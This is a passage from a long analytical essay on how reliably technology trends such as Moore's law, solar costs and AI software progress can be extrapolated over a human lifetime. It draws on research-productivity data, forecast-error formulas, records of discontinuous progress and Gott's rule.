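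The best available technology follows the same path in both cases until about year 24, so a forecaster who charts only the leading technology can't tell before then whether its successor, C, will be late. A forecaster who also measured C would know sooner. In year 20, C has reached half of B's level if it is on time, but only about a thousandth of it if it is late.

Experts disagree about how well anyone can foresee the next technology. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, argues that most major inventions were widely anticipated. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, working in different cities, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In Ayres's model, research yields the most just after a breakthrough and then less and less, until engineers reach a barrier that they often understand but can't yet overcome. For example, scientists in the 17th century knew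 that navigators needed a clock that kept time on a moving ship, but good spring steel was hard to make until the 1740s.

Pierre Gonod, in a 1990 United Nations report also called *Technological Forecasting*, was less optimistic. He wrote that nobody had foreseen the transistor, the microprocessor or the laser. His view is compatible with Ayres's on timing, since Ayres also thought the date of a breakthrough was very hard to predict. The outcome in the example above depends on that date.

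Envelope charts also make succession look more dependable than it is, because people draw them for technologies whose successors arrived. The envelope for human travel speed looked just as convincing in 1961, but it stopped rising within a decade.

Adding S-curves together doesn't solve the problem. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. It concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrived. The data on AI systems ended in 2023, so the fitted midpoint fell next to the last data point, as we would expect from the bias in early S-curve fits. The paper also leaves open whether a fundamental innovation will arrive, which is what an envelope forecast tries to predict.

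### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress towards a Singularity would slow for a different reason, which they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation.

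AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines the argument. Engineers could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate enormously, and copying its structure would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts Allen and Greaves's comparison with a bird, whose flight a programmer couldn't simulate from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone, because flight also depends on how the parts work together.

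In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the book he wrote to answer such criticisms. He also argued that the brain's design can't be impossibly complicated, because the genome has to specify it. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information after compression, with roughly half of it relevant to the brain, which is less than many computer programs contain. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The genome also relies on cell chemistry to turn its instructions into a brain.

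Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning would let engineers simulate a brain without understanding it. AI developers instead made progress mostly by building from scratch. They trained large networks on huge amounts of data, and the networks learned abilities that nobody had worked out how to program. Allen and Greaves therefore seem to have overestimated how much AI depended on neuroscience. There is much better evidence for their broader claim that each advance makes the next one harder.

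### The rising cost of Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a constant rate. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once achieved 35% growth a year and the same growth now takes 18,000, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

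They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. This measures effort better than a headcount because spending covers equipment as well as people and gives less weight to lower-paid researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The exact figure is uncertain, and a 2017 draft of the paper put the increase at 75-fold. In both versions, the steady growth described by Moore's law has depended on a large and growing research effort.

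The draft also considers an objection that believers in envelope curves would raise. Perhaps research gets harder within each technology, but new technologies keep providing easy discoveries. If so, research productivity should hold up across the whole economy. Yet the effective number of researchers in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had been stable or falling. New technologies kept arriving, but they didn't reduce the research effort needed for growth. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, cites a later study that applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar conclusion.

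One reason for caution is that the number of researchers and the difficulty of research affect each other. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast partly because the industry expanded its research so fast. If the industry had expanded its research more slowly, productivity might also have fallen more slowly.

### Why constant growth needs growing effort

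We can write the finding as an equation. Let A be the level of the technology, S the research effort, and a and β constants:

growth rate of A = a × S / A^β

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing exponentially forever. If β is above zero, every advance makes further percentage growth harder. To keep the growth rate at a constant g, S must rise in proportion to A^β. Since A grows at rate g, S must grow at about βg.

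Research effort grew 18-fold over about 44 years, or 6.8% a year. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, so β was 6.8/35, or about 0.19. Each doubling of density therefore took about 14% more research effort than the one before.

Over 75 years, growth of 6.8% a year multiplies the effort by about 140. If 100,000 people did this research today, keeping up the pace would eventually take 14 million, more than all the world's researchers in 2018. With the draft's 75-fold increase, the effort would have to rise about 1,600-fold. Companies can recruit from more countries and spend a larger share of their income on research, but neither can increase exponentially for a lifetime. Population can't either, and the United Nations expects it to peak this century.

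The equation also shows what would happen if effort stopped growing. After t years, the growth rate would be:

g / (1 + βgt)

With constant effort, growth in chip density would slow from 35% a year to about 6% after 75 years. Density would double 13 or 14 times instead of about 38. That would still be a gain of more than 10,000-fold, but it would fall short of the exponential trend by a factor of about 20 million.

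### Could AI supply the researchers?

AI could remove the shortage of researchers, because companies can copy software far faster than people can train scientists. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research. It focuses on software because software can improve without new chip factories.

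Suppose the number of computers is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many AI researchers. Then S is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A / A^β = A^(1 − β)

If β is below 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so growth is hyperbolic. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the difficulty of the work grows faster than the number of AI researchers, so the growth rate falls.

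Forethought expresses the same condition in terms of the returns to research, which are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In this model, the returns are 1/β, so progress accelerates when they exceed 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
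| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Hyperbolic |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Linear |

Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress still accelerates. Chip density had returns of about 5, far above the threshold, despite the 18-fold rise in research effort. Its growth didn't accelerate, because denser chips didn't automatically lead to more chip researchers.

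Even with low returns, automation could bring a large temporary surge. Eth and Davidson expect that companies could soon run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose automation makes the starting pace in the bottom row of the table 100 times faster. Software would then double between six and seven times in the first year but only about six more times in the following 74 years, so extrapolating from the first year would greatly overestimate later growth.

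### The dispute over returns and computing power

Eth and Davidson estimated the returns by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They concluded that software has probably improved faster, which puts the returns above 1. They think AI systems might then improve dramatically within months, even without more computing power.

The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but argues that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

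The estimated returns to software research depend heavily on how we count computing power. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and companies have been giving them far more every year. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles each year while the number of researchers grows by 40%. If researchers are the only input, the returns are about 2. Now suppose that experimental computing also triples each year, and that people and computing matter equally. Total research input then grows slightly faster than software improves. Automation would increase only the researchers' half of that input, so the effective returns would be about 0.5, and the same progress in software would imply a slowdown instead of an explosion.

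Eth and Davidson consider this bottleneck, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training more efficient, so AI researchers might get more from the same computers. That is plausible, but those algorithms came from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Nobody has observed how fast software improves when very many researchers have to share a fixed supply of computers, so a confident estimate on either side is hard to justify.

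### Physical limits within a lifetime

The laws of physics do limit technology, but engineers have often mistaken the limits of a design for the limits of physics. In a 1969 article in IEEE Spectrum, Robert Keyes warned that heat would stop computer logic from getting more than about ten times faster. The fastest computer that year ran at about 36 MHz. By 2005, an ordinary PC processor ran about 100 times faster.

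Some limits apply to every technology. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes one in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that the present era of growth must be a brief period in human history. But 8,200 years is more than a hundred lifetimes, so this limit is almost no help in predicting growth over the next lifetime.

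Energy use would reach a limit sooner. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If human energy use grew 2% a year, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. If it came from sources other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion, the Earth's average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to roughly 70°C, even without any greenhouse effect from burning fuel.

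After 75 years of 2% growth, however, energy use would be only 4.4 times higher, or less than a thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. Economic growth may not need even that much energy. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) had come to doubt that exponential growth would last until 2100, partly because machines were no longer getting much better at turning fuel into useful work. He thought US growth might soon stop. By 2025, the US economy was more than 40% larger than when he wrote, although energy use had barely changed.

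A quantity that doubles every two years can run into energy limits within a human lifetime. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts. If the world's total computing doubled every two years without becoming more efficient, then after about 17 years data centers would use more energy than all of humanity uses today. After about 43 years, they would need as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight.

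Computers will become more efficient, but the efficiency of conventional designs has a limit too. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit calculation. If every calculation has to erase at least 16 bits, efficiency can improve by at most a factor of about 15 million, or 24 doublings.

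A two-year doubling time gives 37.5 doublings in 75 years. Even if engineers achieved all 24 doublings in efficiency, data centers would need more than 25 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get around Landauer's limit, but it is still at an early stage.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 stays within this limit because it needs only 13 or 14 more doublings of computing power per dollar. A lifetime at the same pace would need about 56, and better efficiency could provide at most about 24. Because the energy a dollar can buy limits how much computing it can buy, most of the other 32 would need either a new kind of computer or energy many millions of times cheaper.

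## How quickly do the errors of a trend forecast grow?

Even a trend that never reaches a limit is uneven from year to year, so forecasts become less accurate further into the future. Farmer and Lafond calculated how quickly the errors should grow and checked the result against records from dozens of technologies.

### Why shocks accumulate

The usual way to extend an exponential trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage pushes the price of solar modules 20% above the line this year, the forecast for next year is the same as if the shortage had never happened.

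Farmer and Lafond instead use a model called a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the price, μ is the drift, or average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock. Each year's price starts from last year's price rather than from a fixed trend line. A 20% shock therefore stays in the price until later shocks cancel it, and after 75 years y includes the sum of 75 shocks.

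The error of a forecast across a lifetime depends heavily on the choice of model. Suppose 38 yearly prices scatter around a fixed line with a standard deviation of 0.24 in the logarithm. The standard error of a 75-year forecast is then a factor of about 1.5. If 0.24 is instead the typical size of the shocks in a random walk, the standard error is a factor of about 37. Most records of technology are too short for statistical tests to distinguish between the models, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially for forecasts a few years ahead.

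### The error formula

We forecast by extending the average past rate of change from the latest price. The error has two sources. Let K be the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of the shocks), m the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ the forecast horizon in years.

- **Future shocks.** Each shock has a variance of K², so τ independent shocks have a total variance of K²τ.
- **The estimated drift.** An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

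Adding them gives the variance of the forecast error:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the true past rate matters more than future shocks. With a short record, we also have to allow for error in K itself, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. This doubles the expected squared error when m is 5, but adds only 6% when m is 37.

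### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond collected records for 66 technologies, including beer, solar modules, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount.

Each hindcast used six years of data to forecast every later year in the record. Moving the six-year window forward one year at a time produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Dividing each error by the technology's estimated volatility made it possible to compare steady technologies with erratic ones.

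The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The likely reason is autocorrelation, which here means that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so shocks cancel each other less often. In an extended model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximation for long records and horizons, in which autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the forecast errors by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9 for θ = 0.63.

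When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the individual records, it averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may therefore be making up for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time.

Errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If rates of improvement had changed often, the older data would probably have made the forecasts worse. But in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

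Their forecast for solar modules has held up so far. The price in 2024 was well below the trend they had extended from 2013, but within two standard errors of it.

### Two forecasts for 75 years

The formula gives very different results for transistors and for primary aluminum, which is aluminum smelted from ore instead of scrap. For transistors, the calculation is:

0.24 × √(75 + 75²/37) = 3.6

This is the standard error of the logarithm, so the price itself has a standard error of a factor of e^3.6, or about 37.

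| | Price of a transistor | Price of primary aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Yearly volatility | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Yearly changes in the record | 37 | 39 |
| Predicted fall in 75 years | 19 quadrillion-fold | 4.5-fold |
| One standard error | Factor of 37 | Factor of 3.3 |
| One standard error, with θ = 0.63 | Factor of 140 | Factor of 5 |

An error of a factor of 37 would be too large for most business plans, but it is small compared with the predicted 19-quadrillion-fold fall in the price of transistors. Even allowing for autocorrelation, the predicted fall is more than seven standard errors from no change. If the same process continued for a lifetime, transistors would almost certainly become enormously cheaper.

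The forecast for aluminum gives very little information, because the range within two standard errors runs from a 48-fold fall in price to a price 2.4 times higher. The chance that aluminum would be no cheaper after 75 years is about 10%, or 18% with autocorrelation.

Fast trends are usually more volatile, which limits their advantage. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Transistor prices were unusually steady for such a fast trend. If they had been as volatile as we would expect from their rate of improvement, one standard error would be a factor of about 400 instead of 37.

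DNA sequencing had a fast trend, high volatility and a short record. Its drift was −0.84 and its volatility was 0.83, estimated from only 12 yearly changes, so one standard error over 75 years is a factor of about 250 million. Over just ten years, from early 2012 to 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 16-fold, whereas that drift implies a fall of about 4,400-fold. The forecast would have been wrong by a factor of almost 300, which is only about 1.6 standard errors.

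### What the formula leaves out

The transistor forecast depends on the process staying the same. If prices fell at the old rate for 20 years and then stopped falling, the 75-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of nearly a trillion. That is 7.6 standard errors, which is practically impossible under the formula. But trends do stop, and the fall in transistor costs had already begun to slow by 2012. For a fast trend with a long record, a structural break is therefore a much greater risk than ordinary shocks.

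Farmer and Lafond's data contain several structural breaks, which add to the errors they measured. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence for forecasts of up to 20 years, but it doesn't extend easily to 75.

Suppose the yearly drift in transistor prices also changes at random, typically by 0.02 each year. This has a modest effect on the forecast at first, because a change in the rate takes time to affect the price much. At 20 years, it raises one standard error from a factor of 3.8 to a factor of 5.5. At 75 years, it raises it from a factor of 37 to a factor of about 4,400. Hindcasts over 20 years could therefore easily miss this source of error, even though it dominates over a lifetime.

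Farmer and Lafond also checked horizons of up to 73 years and found no significant change in their results. However, every forecast of more than 34 years in that check was about milk in the United States, because that was their only record with more than 40 data points.

The choice of technologies probably makes the results look better too. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond left out include crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They reasonably wanted to study technologies that improve, but they judged improvement from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could fail their test, even though its early record would have looked promising.

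The economist William Nordhaus warns in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* that laws like Moore's work, almost by definition, only for technologies that survive, so they can't predict what will happen to very young ones.

### Forecasts from cumulative production

Some forecasters relate costs to cumulative production, the total amount of a product ever made, instead of time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimate a fall of 23% per doubling for solar modules.

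In a test on 51 of the same technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than extending the trend over time. Even that small advantage depended on the hindcasts using actual figures for later production, which real forecasters don't have.

The two methods give similar results because production has usually grown exponentially as well. In the solar record, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of the price fell by 0.38 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying these figures gives a fall of 0.121 a year in the logarithm of the price, which matches the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

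The agreement between Wright's law and the price trend over time can't last a lifetime. If cumulative production of solar modules kept growing at that rate for 75 years, it would rise 23 billion-fold, and the Earth doesn't receive nearly enough sunlight to power so many. If it instead grows another thousandfold and then almost stops, Wright's law implies that modules will become about 14 times cheaper, while extending the price trend for 75 years implies about 8,700 times cheaper.

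Wright's law is therefore a reason to expect a structural break when a market fills up, but only if production makes costs fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Falling prices also attract buyers, which raises production, so part of the causation runs from price to production. Some technologies have also improved substantially with little growth in production.

### Later tests

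Newer studies mostly support simple trend models over the alternatives, but they also show that breaks in a trend can make the models' forecasts wrong. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Models based on time or cumulative production were more accurate than the experts, whose ranges also tended to be too narrow. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, as governments and markets began to favor clean energy. Farmer and Lafond's longer forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so we can't correct for breaks by always making a forecast more cautious.

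More complicated curves have not done clearly better. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond S-curves* that S-curves were about as accurate as a simple ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that includes the random walk as a basic case. They therefore prefer the simple model. Their own neural network did no better on established technologies, but its average error on emerging ones was 18% lower than that of the next best method. Tsai and colleagues describe a study of two welding technologies in which an S-curve gave the best forecasts for one and an ARIMA model for the other.

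Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, examined models that had predicted limits to the growth of solar and onshore wind power, and found that many of their results were not statistically robust. Worldwide growth in both had not significantly departed from an exponential, and he found no reliable signs of when it would. When he forecast the components of cost separately, he found that solar power still had room to get cheaper, but wind power might soon reach its minimum cost. A single trend line for total cost can't show this, because one component may keep getting cheaper after the others have stopped.

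Progress may also come in larger jumps than the random walk implies. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogs. For 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted any rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and 78% of these advances were over within a year. Part of this pattern comes from tracking records, which can only rise or stay the same. In a larger sample of 204 capabilities, adding data on products and manufacturers did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

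Jumps like these matter less over long horizons. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with occasional very large shocks and found that the shocks mainly increased the errors of short-term forecasts. Many independent shocks average out over decades, but a lasting change in the rate does not.

### Breaks that speed up progress

Structural breaks can also make a forecast far too low. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a record that had been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five and is 95 years ahead of its trend.

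Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Many of these trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, but ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies roughly a 7% chance in 75 years. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

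Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten events, including these three:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.
- **Transatlantic flight.** In 1919, the first nonstop flight crossed the ocean about four times faster than the best passenger ships. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the record until they could fly far enough.
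- **The *Great Eastern*.** This British ship of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for 40 years.

A forecaster who tracked airplanes as well as ships could have foreseen the jump in transatlantic speed, but nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the record of chemical explosives. The *Great Eastern* was a single jump that did not start a faster trend.

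A measure of overall performance is probably safer to extrapolate than a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Trends in single features had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Engineers often care mainly about something else, so one unusual project can easily set a record for a feature.

For a long forecast, a lasting change in the growth rate matters more than a single jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

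Airspeed illustrates both the pattern and its limits. In 1956, a British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record to 1,132 mph. AI Impacts found that the record grew by an average of 16 mph a year before that flight and 129 mph a year afterwards. A forecast using the old rate would have been badly wrong for the next decade. Over the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, however, the old rate gives the better forecast. It predicts a record of about 2,250 mph, which is within 3% of the one that still stands, though largely by luck, while the new rate predicts about 10,000 mph.

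## How often does a trend last another lifetime?

Farmer and Lafond's formula estimates how far a trend is likely to stray if the process behind it stays the same. To forecast 75 years ahead, a forecaster also needs to know how likely the trend is to last that long. The obvious way to estimate this is to take many past trends of the same age and count how many continued for another 75 years, but there is no agreed count.

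### Why there is no agreed base rate

People notice a trend because it has already grown a lot, which makes trends look more durable than they are. Suppose 1,000 technologies start improving exponentially, and every trend has a 50% chance of ending in each decade, whatever its age. About 31 will last fifty years, and a writer who charts only those will show half a century of unbroken exponential growth every time. But each of those 31 has only a 50% chance of lasting another decade, and about one chance in 180 of lasting another 75 years.

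Databases have a similar bias. Companies and agencies keep long records of products that sell, but few people continue to record the price of a product after it fails. Researchers may then drop some of the records, as Farmer and Lafond did with 13 technologies that had not clearly improved.

Long records are also rare. To learn whether a trend that had already lasted 75 years continued for another 75, we need a series that begins by 1876. The cost of lighting in Britain and the output of the US economy have records that long, but both changed slowly. The records for transistors, solar modules and DNA sequencing all start too late. So we have no direct evidence of how often a trend as fast as Moore's law lasts two lifetimes.

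Adding more series helps less than one might expect, because related technologies tend to rise and stall together. For example, transistor counts, transistor prices and computing power per dollar all depend on the same factories. Ten series with an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The count would also depend on whether a trend must keep a steady rate to qualify as lasting. The cost of sequencing a genome has fallen throughout its record, but the rate of decline changed sharply around 2008 and again a few years later. We could count this as one trend that lasted, or as two that ended if we require a steady rate.

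### Gott's rule

Without a base rate, a forecaster might estimate how much longer a trend will last from its age alone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of a way to do this when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) reprints his account. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. That meant the Wall had between two years and eight months left (if three-quarters of its life had passed) and 24 years left (if a quarter had). The Wall came down 20 years later.

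The general rule takes only a few steps. Let T be the age of a trend and F the number of years it has left. The fraction of its life that has already passed is T/(T + F). If the present is a random point in the trend's life, this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least h more years when the fraction is no larger than T/(T + h), and the chance of that is:

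T / (T + h)

| Age of the trend | Chance of 20 more years | Chance of 75 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33% | 12% |
| 30 years | 60% | 29% |
| 60 years | 75% | 44% |
| 75 years | 79% | 50% |
| 150 years | 88% | 67% |

For computing, the rule gives a 45% chance of another 75 years if the trend started with Moore's article in 1965, and 63% if it started in 1900, near the beginning of Kurzweil's chart. If we think a new trend began around 2004, when clock speeds stalled, the chance is only 23%. The rule can't be used to determine which start date is right. Kurzweil's forecast only requires the trend to last until 2045, and a trend that began in 1965 has about a 76% chance of lasting that long.

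Many writers call the idea Lindy's law, a name the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took from an anecdote about comedians' careers. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the popular versions of the law conflict. Gott's rule says that the median remaining life equals the present age, while Mandelbrot's version says that the average remaining life does. They can't both be true, because a few very long-lived cases pull the average far above the median. Ord also describes a model by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness drifts at random until it falls too low for the thing to survive.

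In all three versions, the chance that a trend T years old will last h more years is T/(T + h) raised to a power. The power is 1 for Gott, 2 for Mandelbrot and ½ for Taleb's model. A 61-year-old trend therefore has a 45%, 20% or 67% chance, respectively, of lasting another 75 years.

### The dispute over the rule

Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) and later tested it using a 95% range, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that the range was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose cases were settled. Of the 44 New York plays and musicals running when the 1993 article came out, 40 had since closed, and the range was right for all 40.

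These tests are easier to pass than they look. For a trend that is 61 years old, the 95% range runs from 19 months to about 2,400 years. Ord also shows that if we estimate everyone's remaining lifespan once in each year of their life, Gott's median will be too high half the time and too low half the time, however long people live. The individual estimates can still be terrible. For example, the rule gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 120.

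In 1999, the physicist Carlton Caves offered Gott a bet about this. He collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, giving Gott odds of two to one. Gott declined, replying that the rule applies to a random dog and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that he would have won all six bets.

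Gott's reply defends the rule as a statement about random samples but makes it less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster already knows roughly how old a particular trend is and may have picked it for its age.

Caves argues that a forecaster who knows something's current age should start from prior beliefs about how long such things last, then rule out every lifespan shorter than that age. This gives Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a lifespan L is proportional to 1/L². The chance of surviving past any age is then inversely proportional to that age, so the chance of getting from T to T + h is T/(T + h). These prior beliefs imply no typical lifespan, so Caves accepts the rule when we can't identify any relevant timescale and rejects it otherwise.

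Baseball shows how much a timescale can matter. When Caves wrote in 2008, the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series since 1908, and they did not win again until 2016. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance of winning every year, the chance of such a drought would be 3.5%.

The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a more modest version of Gott's idea. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two erupting, one that started ten minutes ago and one that started ten years ago. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on for longer. Elliott Sober had objected that someone without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland agree that data override the rule, but point out that we sometimes need a forecast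 before we can get any. Monton had earlier co-written an attack on Gott, Monton and Roush's *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), but in 2005 he added a note saying that he now thought Gott was mostly right.

Gott also puts data first. In May 1993, Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days, so the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. The Constitution's rules, including the two-term limit, narrowed it much further, to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more days, leaving at the end of his second term.

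### A second argument for the same number

Ord gives a reason to use a trend's age to predict how much longer it will last, without assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If every mixture is equally likely beforehand and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If we treat each year as a draw and a black ball as the end of the trend, a trend that has lasted 61 years has a 62/137 chance of lasting another 75, or about 45%, the same as Gott's figure.

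In this calculation, a trend that has lasted a long time was probably sturdy from the start, because fragile trends tend to end early. It doesn't become sturdier with age. If half of all trends have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance, a new trend has a 24% chance of lasting 75 years. After 50 years, over 99% of the surviving trends are of the sturdier kind, and the chance of lasting another 75 years has risen to 47%.

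The chance of lasting another lifetime can't rise any further, since no trend in this example has a yearly risk of ending below 1%. Ord makes the general point that extra age eventually stops helping if the risk can't be arbitrarily close to zero. The effect also disappears if the risk rises exponentially over time, as the human risk of death does in later life. The risk may rise this way for a technology that is running into a fixed limit.

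### Where technology trends depart from the rule

Forecasters often know more about a technology than its age. Lamps have been getting more efficient for about 200 years, so Gott's rule gives a 73% chance that they will keep improving for another 75. But the best lamps can become only about twice as efficient as they are now before they reach a physical limit.

The moment at which people examine a trend may not be random either. Gott says he wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Forecasters may also examine technology trends at special times. The rule will tend to underestimate how much longer a trend will last if they start charting it soon after it begins, and may overestimate this if they wait until its growth has become spectacular.

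Two famous trends had outcomes that were unlikely under the rule. Moore had about six years of data in 1965, so transistor counts had an 11% chance of growing for another fifty years, which they did. When Stine published his speed curves in 1961, the official airspeed record had been rising for 55 years. It had only a 21% chance of ceasing to rise within 15 years, but nobody has beaten the speed set in 1976. Neither case refutes the rule, since unlikely things happen and both trends are famous partly because of how they turned out.

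Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law only as a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Anyone who does should use that knowledge first. The essay argues that someone who predicts an early slowdown should either present a model of the process or explain why they reject the default. That demand is reasonable when the forecast is short compared with the trend's age. Over a lifetime, the same default can support predicting that a trend will end, because under Lindy's law a ten-year-old trend has an 88% chance of ending within 75 years.

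### Which past cases resemble a transformation?

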